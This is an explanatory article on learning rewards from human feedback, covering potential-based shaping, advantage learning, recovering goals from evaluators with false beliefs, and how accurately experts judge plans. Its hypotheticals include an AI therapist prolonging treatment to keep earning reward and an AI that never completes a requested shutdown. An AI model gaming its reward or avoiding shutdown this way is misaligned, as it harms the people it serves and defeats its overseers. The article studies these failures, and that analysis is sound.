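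Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment often involves asking a patient to resist a compulsion, such as handwashing, for a minute at first, then for longer. A reward learned from comparisons of therapy transcripts would probably score a short abstention highly, because it is a step towards a cure. But once a patient is cured and leaves, the AI gets no more reward from treating them. It might therefore keep asking patients to resist for one minute and never for longer. Marklund and colleagues think the company would notice and fix this, but that another means might then take its place and need another fix.

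In their other hypothetical, people want an AI to shut down, so each step towards shutting down has a high value. If the reward conflates means with goals, the AI would be rewarded for these steps, and it could keep getting rewarded only by never completing the shutdown.

### Bonuses that cancel

In both the bicycle case and the complaints example, the AI gains something by approaching a good state and loses nothing by moving away again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to give the same kind of hint safely. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising the state looks. For a step from s to s′, the AI receives its ordinary reward plus a bonus of

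F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. A step to a more promising state usually earns a bonus, and a step back costs one.

To see why this is safe, add up the bonuses along a trajectory that starts in s₀, discounting them in the usual way:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The remainder depends only on the starting state, which the AI did not choose. The bonuses therefore change every policy's return from that state by the same amount. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, and a policy that is nearly optimal with the bonuses is also nearly optimal without them. Without discounting, the proof requires that the task always ends and that the end state has a potential of 0.

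Without discounting, the bonuses round any loop add up to exactly zero. For a loop from A to B to C and back to A, they are

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Klassen illustrates this with a simplified version of the bicycle. Each move scores −1, and reaching the goal scores 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction, a move forward scores 2 and a move back scores −1. Each round trip then gains 1 point, so with no discounting the bicycle can ride back and forth for ever and collect more than 100. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each square towards the goal, a move forward still scores 2, but a move back scores −4. The round trip then loses 2 points, as it would with no bonuses.

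The same method fixes the sales assistant's reward. The flawed proxy in effect added 2 to every minute of talking, turning −1 into +1. The corrected reward instead gives the talking state a potential of 2 and the other states a potential of 0. The assistant receives 2 when a customer arrives, nothing extra while the conversation continues, and −2 when it closes the sale. Endless talking now earns a single bonus of 2 and then −1 a minute, so its long-run average is −1 a minute. Closing every sale earns 19 + 2 − 2 = 19 per cycle, or 0.19 a minute as before. The theorem strictly covers only tasks that end or that discount later rewards, and this task does neither. But the bonuses here never add up to more than 2, however long the shop stays open, so they don't affect the long-run average.

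The proof holds even if the potential is inaccurate. The owner could give a high potential to states in which many customers have discounts, and the best policy would stay the same even if discounts did not work, though training would take longer. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a program with these bonuses learns exactly as a program without them would if its initial value estimates included the potentials. The owner's hunch therefore acts as part of the initial estimates, which is where the old rule of reinforcement learning would put it, and training can correct it.

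The most helpful potential is the true value of each state, because it already accounts for future rewards. Nobody knows those values at the start of training, and rougher potentials may not save much time. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based bonuses with ordinary ones on a humanoid robot. The potential-based bonuses sped up learning only marginally, but they were much less sensitive to scaling.

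Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added bonus is safe in every environment. Other forms can be safe in particular environments. For example, the reward of 1 for talking was safe when customers came every 15 minutes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their result by identifying, for any task, every change to the reward that leaves the best policies unchanged. But the designer has to know how the environment works to rely on one of these other changes.

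Potential-based bonuses are of limited use for human feedback, because the designer has to know which part of the reward is advice. Each of the owner's ratings is a single number that mixes what she wants with what she thinks will work, and the designer cannot subtract the potential until someone has separated the two.

### Scoring the action instead of the state

A program can use one kind of advice as its whole reward without any separating. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret, as the same group's earlier experiments suggested, while the learning program assumes that they add up rewards. The program then learns each action's optimal advantage, which measures how much worse the action is than the best one available. The best action scores 0 and every other action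 scores less than 0.

If the program learns these scores exactly, treating them as rewards does no harm. No action scores above 0, so a policy that always takes the best action gets the highest possible return, 0, and any other policy gets less. This doesn't depend on the discount. Optimal advantage is also what the reward becomes, on average, when a designer adds potential-based bonuses with the true value as the potential, because the average of r + γV*(s′) − V*(s) is the return expected after the action minus the value of the state.

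For the sales assistant, closing the sale has an advantage of 0, and talking for another minute has an advantage of about −1.2. An assistant with these rewards closes the sale. The evaluator has the same correct beliefs as the one whose answers produced an assistant that talked forever. That assistant kept talking because the program in Marklund and colleagues' theorem could attach rewards only to states, so it rewarded the customer's presence. The program that Knox and colleagues studied scores each action in each state, so it can score closing above talking without rewarding the conversation itself.

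Real programs learn advantage only approximately, and the errors can make loops worthwhile again. In the earlier delivery van experiment, each move has a reward of −1, so a move towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a move away has an advantage of −2. Suppose the learned scores are all too high by 1.5, an error that comparisons between routes of equal length again cannot reveal. A move towards the destination now scores 1.5 and a move away scores −0.5. Driving back and forth therefore adds 1 to the total score per round trip, and a van that maximises the total never arrives. A van that took the highest-scoring move in each square would still drive straight to its destination.

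Knox and colleagues tested this in simulated grid worlds with preferences generated by the regret model. In 30 of these worlds, programs that used the learned advantage as a reward performed poorly when the comparisons never included steps after the end of the task. Adding those steps, in which nothing more can be gained or lost, moved the best action's score closer to 0. When that score is near 0, using the advantage as a reward works about as well as taking the highest-scoring action at each step. In a separate test on 90 very small worlds, the two approaches performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the highest-scoring loop had a positive or negative total score and whether the best policy was to finish the task.

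Approximate advantage can be a bad reward, but how often it fails depends heavily on the set-up. Knox and colleagues conclude that mistaking it for reward is "not ruinous" on average, and they found that programs learned faster from the learned advantage than from the true reward. They still advise against using it as a reward, because small errors can make a program avoid finishing, or hurry to finish, for no good reason.

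Chatbots trained on human preferences may have worked as well as they have because developers typically train them to maximize the score of each reply on its own. That is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, but it is the right way to use them if they are advantages. It also prevents the chatbot from accumulating a high score by repeating a loop of actions.

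## Can goals be recovered from feedback that rests on wrong beliefs?

If a learning program could separate the shop owner's goal from her theory of what works, it could keep the goal and discard her mistaken belief in discounts. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) proved in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that this is possible in principle if people judge behaviour in a particular way, but it is much less clear that people do judge it that way.

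People's beliefs can change the feedback they give even when their goal stays the same. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026), 211 people, nearly all students, helped plan routes for Elfie, a cartoon elf who had to reach a cookie without falling off a cliff. About half, chosen at random, read that the ground was stable. The rest read that it was slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. The games never showed Elfie walking, so participants couldn't find out which was true. They chose between routes, corrected routes by dragging them, and placed obstacles that forced a new plan.

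Participants who thought the ground was stable favoured the more direct routes along the edges, by about one standard deviation. Their answers about the risk of slipping accounted for between a third and just over half of this shift, depending on whether the map showed grass or ice. The rest might reflect beliefs that this one question did not cover, or a wish to do what the instructions seemed to call for. The three kinds of feedback did not differ detectably. A program that assumed everyone knew the ground conditions would attribute the difference in routes to one group's preference for longer routes.

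### Giving beliefs a place in the model

Marklund and Van Roy suppose that a person scores a partial trajectory σ by its bootstrapped return:

score(σ) = R(σ) + V(end)

R(σ) is the partial return, and V is her estimate of the reward still to come, which may be mistaken. As in the earlier models, the logistic function turns the difference between two scores into the probability of a choice. The learning program estimates both r and V from her choices, then trains the AI on r alone.

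Their example is a robot in a grid with a treasure. Suppose the grid is a corridor of seven squares, the robot starts on square 2, the treasure is on square 7, and each step carries a penalty of 1. One clip shows the robot stepping left to square 1, and the other shows it taking two steps right to square 4. Two evaluators both want the robot to reach the treasure quickly. The first knows that the corridor has a wall at each end, but the second believes that it wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. The treasure is worth the same to both, so the table includes only the step penalties.

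| | One step left | Two steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 |
| Value of the last square, believing in walls | −6 | −3 |
| Value of the last square, believing in wrap-around | −1 | −3 |
| Bootstrapped return, believing in walls | −7 | −5 |
| Bootstrapped return, believing in wrap-around | −2 | −5 |

The first evaluator prefers the step to the right 88% of the time, and the second prefers the step to the left 95% of the time. Suppose a program has to learn from the second evaluator, who is wrong.

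A program that assumes partial return doesn't model her belief, so it attributes her whole preference to reward. It infers that the step left earns 3 points more reward than the two steps right, when the true difference is 1 point. As in the earlier case, the program mixes value into reward, but here the value is also wrong.

The regret model includes the evaluator's beliefs but assumes they are correct. The evaluator thinks the best move from square 1 is left, because she believes it would take the robot straight to the treasure. The program correctly predicts that the robot would only bump into the wall. Since it assumes she expects this too, it can explain her judgment only by inferring that she wants the robot to bump into the wall, and a robot trained on that reward will do so.

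The bootstrapped-return program can fit the same answers by giving square 1 a high V and leaving the penalty for each step at 1. If the program then discards V and plans with a correct map, the robot goes right. However, a single comparison can't show whether the answer comes from r or V, so the program needs other comparisons that separate them.

### Two trajectories with the same end

The most useful comparisons for this purpose are between partial trajectories that end in the same state, s. The difference between their scores is then

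[R(σ₁) + V(s)] − [R(σ₂) + V(s)] = R(σ₁) − R(σ₂)

The belief V(s) cancels, whatever it is. If one robot reaches square 4 in two steps and another takes four, both evaluators prefer the quicker one 88% of the time, even though they disagree about the walls.

In this precise sense, comparing results isolates what people want. If two years leave the shop with the same customers, stock and reputation, the owner's comparison depends only on what happened during them. A finished task is a special case because nothing comes afterwards, so V is zero for both trajectories.

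Chatbot developers usually do the opposite. They show an evaluator two replies to the same prompt, so the trajectories start in the same state but end in different ones. Matching the end states would be difficult, because two conversations hardly ever leave a user in exactly the same state.

Cancellation also requires the person to look at where the trajectory actually ended. Someone who judges by regret instead asks whether each action was right given her beliefs about what works. If she believes turning left at the wall works, she would approve of a robot that did so, even though the clip showed it going nowhere.

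### What the theorem guarantees

Marklund and Van Roy's alignment theorem rests on two axioms. The first is that some reward function captures what the person wants, so that she prefers futures, or gambles over futures, with more expected long-run reward. The second is that she judges short pieces of a future by her beliefs about how things will continue, preferring one piece to another exactly when she would prefer the whole future she believes will follow from it. Those beliefs may be false, but she has to use the same ones for every comparison.

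If both axioms hold, at least one pair of r and V explains all her preferences between partial trajectories. In every such pair, r ranks whole futures as she would. Her beliefs affect the recovered reward only by adding the same constant to every step.

The proof considers only trajectories that end in the same state, so her beliefs cancel out. Her preferences among single steps then give the order of the rewards, and her preferences among longer trajectories give their sizes. Suppose the best step is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. If she is indifferent between a long run of a middling step and an equally long run of 30% best steps and 70% worst steps, the middling step is worth 0.3.

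This result is strong, but it concerns an idealised person. It requires her preferences between all sequences of states and actions, including impossible ones, such as a robot jumping across the grid. The second axiom also requires her to believe that the starting state has no effect on what happens in the long run. That excludes an owner who thinks a bad season could close the shop for ever while a good one would keep it open. Marklund and Van Roy relax the axiom by adding imaginary states, which extends the theorem to people who ignore the future altogether, but V must still be finite.

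The unknown constant is harmless in the endless futures that the theorem covers, but it can matter a great deal in a task that ends, as it did for the delivery van that preferred to drive around forever. An AI that recovers the goal must still learn how to reach it. For example, a program that had recovered the owner's goal of keeping customers loyal would have to find out whether discounts or faster delivery achieved that.

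### Fifteen thousand comparisons for 25 squares

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 by 5 grid and stay there. The reward was 1 in that corner and 0 elsewhere. Both people expected the robot to make progress 90% of the time and to stay put otherwise. One knew about the walls, while the other believed the grid wrapped around, and so valued all four corners highly.

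Each comparison showed two short random walks. The researchers removed walks that ended in the same state to make the problem harder. The program recovered the shared reward, a set of 25 numbers, from either person's choices, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the error down to 0.1, with rewards scaled to run from 0 to 1. That would take 300 people making 50 comparisons each, the most that anyone made in the delivery van experiment.

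Learning became much slower when the researchers multiplied one person's values by 2, 4 or 8. The reason lies in the logistic function. Suppose one walk contains 1 more point of reward than the other. If the person thinks the two end states are equally good, the extra point raises the probability that she chooses that walk from 50% to 73%. If she thinks that walk's end state is better by 4 points, the probability rises only from 98.2% to 99.3%. Detecting the smaller change takes well over ten times as many comparisons. Strong opinions about the future therefore make it harder to learn what people think of the present, even though the theorem shows that their choices contain this information.

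Learning was faster when all the walks ended in the same state, and the benefit was greatest when the values were large. But this works only if the things people want happen within the trajectories they compare. The shop earns no reward before December, so comparing springs that end in the same state would never reveal that the owner wants to keep customers. To learn that, some of the trajectories have to show customers staying.

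### Do people judge this way?

The simulated people made choices using the same formula that the program then fitted, so the experiment could not test whether real people use it. Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens if a program assumes one way of judging and people use another. The table shows whether the learned reward matches the person's goals, given unlimited data and a program that knows how the environment works.

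| How the person judges | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| By regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| By bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption of the three because it includes partial return as the case where V is zero everywhere. But no method in the table recovers the goals of someone who judges by regret and has false beliefs. This gap is serious because regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did in the van experiment.

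Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues came closest to testing the alternative in their experiment with tunnels. They tried and failed to encourage a way of judging that is closely related to bootstrapped return but assumes an evaluator who knows how the environment works and expects the best possible behaviour. They left bootstrapped return itself to future work. Shaheen and colleagues' trial doesn't settle the matter either, because it shows that beliefs influence feedback but not whether they do so through the value of the last state.

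*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) uses the idea without trying to remove the beliefs. It trains a policy directly on comparisons of short pieces of behaviour, without learning a reward first. It assumes that the evaluator adds the reward in a piece to her estimate of how well the current policy will do afterwards, and that the error in this estimate stays within a fixed limit. In its formula, a piece of L steps multiplies that error by γ^(L−1), so with γ at 0.99, an error in the forecast after 100 steps counts for only 37% of its size. The analysis nevertheless favours pieces of medium length. The method did better than the alternatives in most of the paper's tests on robot control and language models. It suits evaluators whose forecasts are roughly right, but it would train the owner's faith in discounts directly into the policy.

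Marklund and Van Roy list other simplifications. The person giving feedback sees the full state, whereas real evaluators can be mistaken about what the AI did. Her beliefs also stay fixed while she watches. A real evaluator who saw the robot bump into the left-hand wall might stop believing in wrap-around, and she would then use a different V for her next answer.

### Learning what people believe from what they do

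Earlier researchers tried to infer beliefs from people's own actions. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) assumes that a person acts nearly optimally given her beliefs about how the world works. Its method uses her actions on tasks with known goals to find the beliefs that would make those actions sensible. Researchers can then use these beliefs to interpret her actions when her goal is unknown.

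In a test of this method, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The program inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. It then translated each command into the action that would produce the movement the player expected, and the players landed successfully much more often. When asked whether the game had carried out their intended actions, the players gave an average rating of 2.75 out of 7 without this help and 5.25 with it.

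Reddy and colleagues report that the world the player imagined was usually too difficult to learn when the player's goals were unknown during training. One known goal wasn't enough, because the program could explain any behavior by supposing that the player expected every action to lead straight to the target. Using several different goals ruled out that explanation. For the shop owner, the equivalent would be to watch her make decisions in several businesses where everyone agreed on what she was trying to achieve.

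Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, tried to infer a rater's goals and beliefs together from ratings of a robot's behaviour. They assumed that people rate behaviour by how closely it matches what they would expect of a robot pursuing the right goal. In a simulated 7 by 7 grid, the rater mistakenly believed that the "up" and "down" commands were reversed. Methods that did not allow for mistaken beliefs learned roughly the opposite of the true reward, while the joint method recovered the true reward's pattern.

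The researchers also ran a small study in which people rated a robot fetching coffee in the rain. An umbrella kept the robot dry but could make it spill the coffee. Some participants saw a humanoid robot and others saw one on wheels, with 12 valid responses for each. People thought the humanoid was more likely to spill, although the researchers had made it less likely to. They also cared more about keeping the humanoid dry. The joint method recovered this difference, while a version that assumed people's beliefs were correct found the reverse. The check on participants' goals was a single survey question, so this evidence is encouraging but thin.

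### Why behaviour alone is not enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) explains why all these methods need assumptions about people. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is everything that turns her wishes into behaviour, including her mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function.

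Suppose the owner always chooses discounts. She may want customers to stay and choose what she thinks will keep them. She may want them to leave and always choose what she thinks will serve her wishes worst. Or she may like giving discounts. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching her for longer or in more situations won't show which is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the second account can't be ruled out as too complicated, if complexity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so an account and its reverse are about equally simple. The account in which she wants to do whatever she does is among the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of a person's goals and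 errors would take a considerably longer program. To choose the realistic account, a system that infers goals needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational.

Gong and Zhang reply that the argument applies only when the process that turns goals and beliefs into behaviour is unknown. If a developer assumes a particular process, the data can be reinterpreted in far fewer ways, though they admit that several answers can still fit. Marklund and Van Roy also assume a particular process, in which people tend to choose the trajectory with the higher score. If an owner always chose the lower-scoring one, their program would learn the opposite of her goals. Their theorem is therefore compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that such assumptions are needed, and their way of scoring trajectories is one of them.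 They also have more information than someone who only watches people act, because the evaluator sees what happened in a trajectory and can respond to it.

Developers may not have to specify in advance every mistake people make. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases (2019)*, programs that learned how simulated people planned generally recovered rewards better than programs that assumed the people were perfectly or approximately rational. However, when the simulated people made no random errors, assuming perfect rationality sometimes worked better, because they eventually reached the best location anyway. In further simulations, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models (2022)* found that the error in the inferred reward closely followed how much a false belief had changed the person's actions, so a false belief that rarely affects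 decisions causes little error.

Developers can also try to correct evaluators' beliefs. Dandekar and colleagues recommend regularly showing evaluators representative examples of what the AI currently does. They proved that, in a simple setting, misjudging an action's value by δ lowers the trained AI's return by at most δ/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.99, that bound is 100 times δ, so the guarantee is weak for long tasks. Shaheen and colleagues add that experience may not correct a cautious evaluator, because she can stop the AI from trying the action that would prove her wrong. For example, an owner who is sure that faster delivery is a waste of money may never let her adviser test it.

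## How often are evaluators wrong about what will work?

Researchers can test how accurate evaluators' beliefs are by asking people to rate plans, carrying out the plans whatever the ratings, and comparing the ratings with the results. Few have done this, because carrying out plans that may be bad is expensive. In some fields, experts' ratings were almost useless for picking the better plans, while in others the average of many forecasts came close to the actual results.

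### Research ideas before and after the work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared ratings and results for research projects on language models. Human experts had written some of the ideas, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, had generated the others. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had scored the proposals without knowing which ones the model had generated.

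For the new study, 43 researchers each received one idea, which the organisers picked at random from topics the researcher had chosen. There were 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the papers, with four or five reviewers per paper.

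| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the work, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, although these differences were not statistically significant when each project counted once. The AI ideas' scores did fall significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. A developer who had trained an AI on the first scores would have rewarded it for proposing ideas like Claude's rather than ideas like the experts', a preference the later scores don't support.

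The effectiveness scores are the most informative, because the first reviewers had to guess whether a method would work and the second reviewers could read the results. The average guess for human ideas was almost exactly right, but the guesses hardly helped to identify which ideas would work. The correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, was 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas. The correlation for excitement about AI ideas was −0.32, so the proposals that most excited reviewers tended, if anything, to produce less exciting papers.

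These correlations are imprecise. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.25 and 0.54. Reviewers also disagree with one another, which pulls the measured correlation towards zero even if their judgement has some merit.

Si and colleagues read the reviewers' comments to find out why the scores had changed. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work and rated how interesting it would be if it did. Reviewers of the papers could see that some methods barely beat a simple alternative. They also noticed missing comparisons and methods that needed a lot of computing, problems the proposal reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

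Some AI proposals included plans that were impractical to carry out. One called for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, and a reviewer had praised this as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project had a language model rate the answers instead, to save time and money. Researchers dropped a study with people in this way from six of the AI ideas and from none of the ideas written by humans. Leaving out those six did not change the main findings.

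All the ideas were about prompting language models, which is easy to test, so the results may not apply to larger projects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also far behind current models. The study is better evidence about reviewers than about models, because reviewers have probably improved less since 2024.

### Product changes

Software companies have much more data on whether approved plans work. They get it from controlled online experiments, in which a random group of users sees a new version of a product and the rest see the old one. According to a post from Microsoft's search engine, Bing (2013), fewer than a third of the ideas tested this way improved what they were designed to improve, and the share at Bing itself was lower.

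According to Bytepawn's *Real-world experiments*, Ronny Kohavi, who led much of this work at Microsoft, later said that about a third of ideas made things better, a third made no detectable difference, and a third made things worse. In *Seven rules of thumb for web site experimenters*, Kohavi put Bing's success rate at about 10–20%, which he said was in line with other search engines.

Somebody had thought each of these ideas worth building, so the approvers were wrong at least twice as often as they were right. Their judgement could still be useful. Companies seldom test the ideas they reject, and if only one in fifty of those would have worked, picking ideas of which one in three works takes considerable skill. But some neglected ideas are very good. One change at Bing, whose value people had underestimated, raised revenue by 12% when somebody finally tested it, which was worth more than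 $100 million a year in the United States alone.

The approvers' success rate also affects how far a developer can trust a good test result. Suppose a fraction p of the tested ideas really work, a test detects 80% of those, and 5% of the useless ideas pass by luck. The share of passing ideas that really work is then

0.8p / (0.8p + 0.05(1 − p))

In a test with 80% power and a 5% significance threshold, a statistically significant result has an 89% chance of reflecting a real effect if a third of ideas work, the figure Kohavi gives. That chance falls to 64% if 10% of ideas work, and to about 3% if one in 500 works. Even a developer who learns entirely from outcomes therefore benefits from evaluators who can pick plausible plans to test.

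### Gym programmes and text messages

Product experiments leave out the plans that people rejected. A better test would have people forecast the results of every plan, including the unpromising ones. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) came close to this with 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Thirty scientists in small teams designed four-week programmes of messages and small rewards to encourage exercise. Of these programmes, 45% significantly increased weekly gym visits, by 9% to 27%, but only 8% had an effect that was still measurable after the four weeks. The best programme gave people a tiny reward for returning after a missed workout.

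The researchers also asked behavioural practitioners, public health academics and lay people to forecast the effects. Timmerman Report's *Beware of the expert fallacy but don't fall into the cynicism trap* (2022) reports that they found "no robust correlations" between forecasts and results, and that the forecasts were 9.1 times too optimistic.

Optimism alone doesn't necessarily mislead an AI in training, because an evaluator who overrates every plan by the same amount still ranks the plans correctly. The lack of correlation is more worrying, because it suggests that forecasters couldn't tell the better programmes from the worse ones.

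In *Megastudy scepticism*, Collins (2022) argues that this conclusion is premature because even an excellent forecaster would have had trouble showing any skill. Each forecaster judged only three programmes, so few could compare similar ones side by side. Each programme received about 17 forecasts from lay people, nine from academics and five from practitioners. The real effects were also very close together. The best programme added only 0.4 visits a week, and its effect was statistically indistinguishable from those of more than half of the others.

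*A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) describes a later study with more statistical power, in which researchers sent nearly 700,000 pharmacy patients either one of 22 text-message reminders about flu vaccination or no reminder. All 22 reminders worked. Collins reports that lay people's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.6, while forecasts by the scientists who had designed the reminders did not correlate with them. Neither group predicted the most effective reminder, which told patients that a vaccine was "waiting for you".

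Optimism matters more when somebody has to decide whether a plan is worth doing at all. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) reanalysed forecasts for 126 trials by two American units that design "nudges", small changes meant to influence behaviour. On average, forecasters expected a nudge to raise the share of people who did the desired thing by 4.98 percentage points, but the average measured rise was 1.61. Forecasters who had run more than five such trials still overestimated by 2.2 points. Predicting no effect for every trial would have produced smaller errors than the scientists made, but it would not help anyone choose between plans because it rates them all the same.

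### When experts predict results well

The best evidence in favour of expert forecasts comes from *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016). Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes, under 18 different incentives. Some earned money for each point, for example, and others learned how their performance compared with other people's. After seeing the results for three levels of pay, 208 academics forecast the other 15 results.

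The average of the academics' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and missed by about 5% of the typical score. Individual academics missed by 8%, and the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of theirs. Averaging just five forecasts was much more accurate than relying on one.

Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and academics who had published on a topic forecast its results no better than other academics did. Undergraduates, business students and online workers were worse than the academics at forecasting the size of the effects but just as good at ranking them. The online workers' average ranking correlated 0.95 with the true ranking, compared with 0.83 for the academics.

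Bowen suggests that much of the academics' accuracy may have come from the three results they had seen rather than from their theories. He drew straight lines between those results, assuming that people respond only to how much they earn, and forecast the other results about as well as the academics did. If he is right, a developer may be able to improve evaluators' forecasts by showing them some measured results before asking for their approval.

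*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found a similar pattern across a wider range of subjects. DellaVigna and Vivalt collected forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects, but their average forecast was quite predictive. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

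Expert judgement seems to work best when people have already seen results from the same setting. Ouchi's tin-can factory is the extreme case, because everyone there knows which steps produce a good can. Similarly, Kohavi says a website feature that a competitor has tested and kept is more likely to succeed than a new idea. It also helps if the plans differ a lot in their effects. The key-pressing study compared incentives as different as no pay and 10 cents per 100 points, whereas the gym study compared weak programmes with one another.

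A developer who has to rely on approval can create some of these conditions by asking several evaluators to rank plans, rather than estimate their effects, and averaging the rankings. Past accuracy is a better guide to choosing evaluators than seniority or confidence. In the key-pressing study, people who forecast one result well tended to forecast the others well, especially if they weren't academics.

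### Move 37

Evaluators can also reject good actions. These mistakes are harder to count because rejected actions are rarely tried, but a famous move in the game of Go shows how one could happen. In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. At move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone in a largely open area of the board. According to Google Arts & Culture, one commentator double-checked his screens for a mistake, and another admitted that he had thought the move was one. Google estimated the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and Google DeepMind calls the move pivotal.

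AlphaGo could discover the move's strength because its training rewarded winning rather than experts' approval of each move. Humans can find such moves too. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which he won, was equally unlikely by Google's estimate.

Move 37 shows that experts can mistake a very good action for a blunder, but not how often they do. People remember it because it worked, and most moves that look like mistakes to a professional are presumably mistakes.

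Go is also a special case because its goal is perfectly specified. The rules determine who has won, and winning is all AlphaGo's designers wanted from it. A strange move that wins more games is therefore a better move, and an expert who objects to it is wrong about what works. A program can also play millions of practice games, and losing them does no harm.

Outside games, an evaluator may object to a method because the measure of success omits something she cares about, even if she is right about what works. If a shop's adviser kept more customers by a method that surprised the owner, it might have discovered something about what customers value that her theory had missed, or it might have made accounts harder to close. The number of remaining customers would rise either way. If she refused strange plans, she would miss some discoveries, but she would also prevent some tricks that her measure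 of success could not detect.

### When the AI knows more than the evaluator

AlphaGo surpassed its evaluators at a game, and a model has now surpassed its evaluators at paid work in one part of AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models and human experts choose experiments, using eight tasks in areas such as selecting training data and adapting existing models. Each participant, human or model, described an experiment, a separate AI program wrote the code and ran it, and the participant used the results to choose the next experiment. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single data-centre chip.

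The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would take about 17 hours of computing to match what the best expert attempt achieved in 40. An average run cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert, including the expert's pay.

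If one of these experts had to approve each experiment and accepted only those she would have chosen herself, the AI would be no more efficient than she was, and its 17 hours would become 40. This is close to a worst case. She might well recognise a good experiment that she wouldn't have thought of, and approval would then add far fewer hours. TasteVal doesn't show how many, because its experts designed experiments and did not judge the model's proposals.

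The model's lead did not depend on anything as original as Move 37. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the solutions that AI systems submitted, and none contained a component new to the research literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. An expert could probably follow the reasons for such a combination, so she may judge these experiments better than the commentators judged AlphaGo's move.

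Research judgement can also be measured by agreement with experts. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and treats experienced researchers' preferences as the correct answers. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with those answers 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that scores well on TASTE has learned what these researchers approve of. Nobody carried out the proposals to see whether the preferred ones were better, and the reviewers in Si and colleagues' study show why that matters.

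TasteVal's tasks also gave quick, clear scores, so a developer could have trained on outcomes instead of approval. Approval is more useful when no such score exists, but the model's lead is less certain in those cases. On four of the tasks, the researchers hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0. Its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the model, because the experts could see their scores, and we don't know how they would have done without them.

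The experts' one clear advantage was in judging whether a result was real. In the transcripts the researchers reviewed, the experts with the best attempts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another strong model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. An evaluator who knows less than the AI about what to try could therefore still improve its work by insisting on repeat runs.

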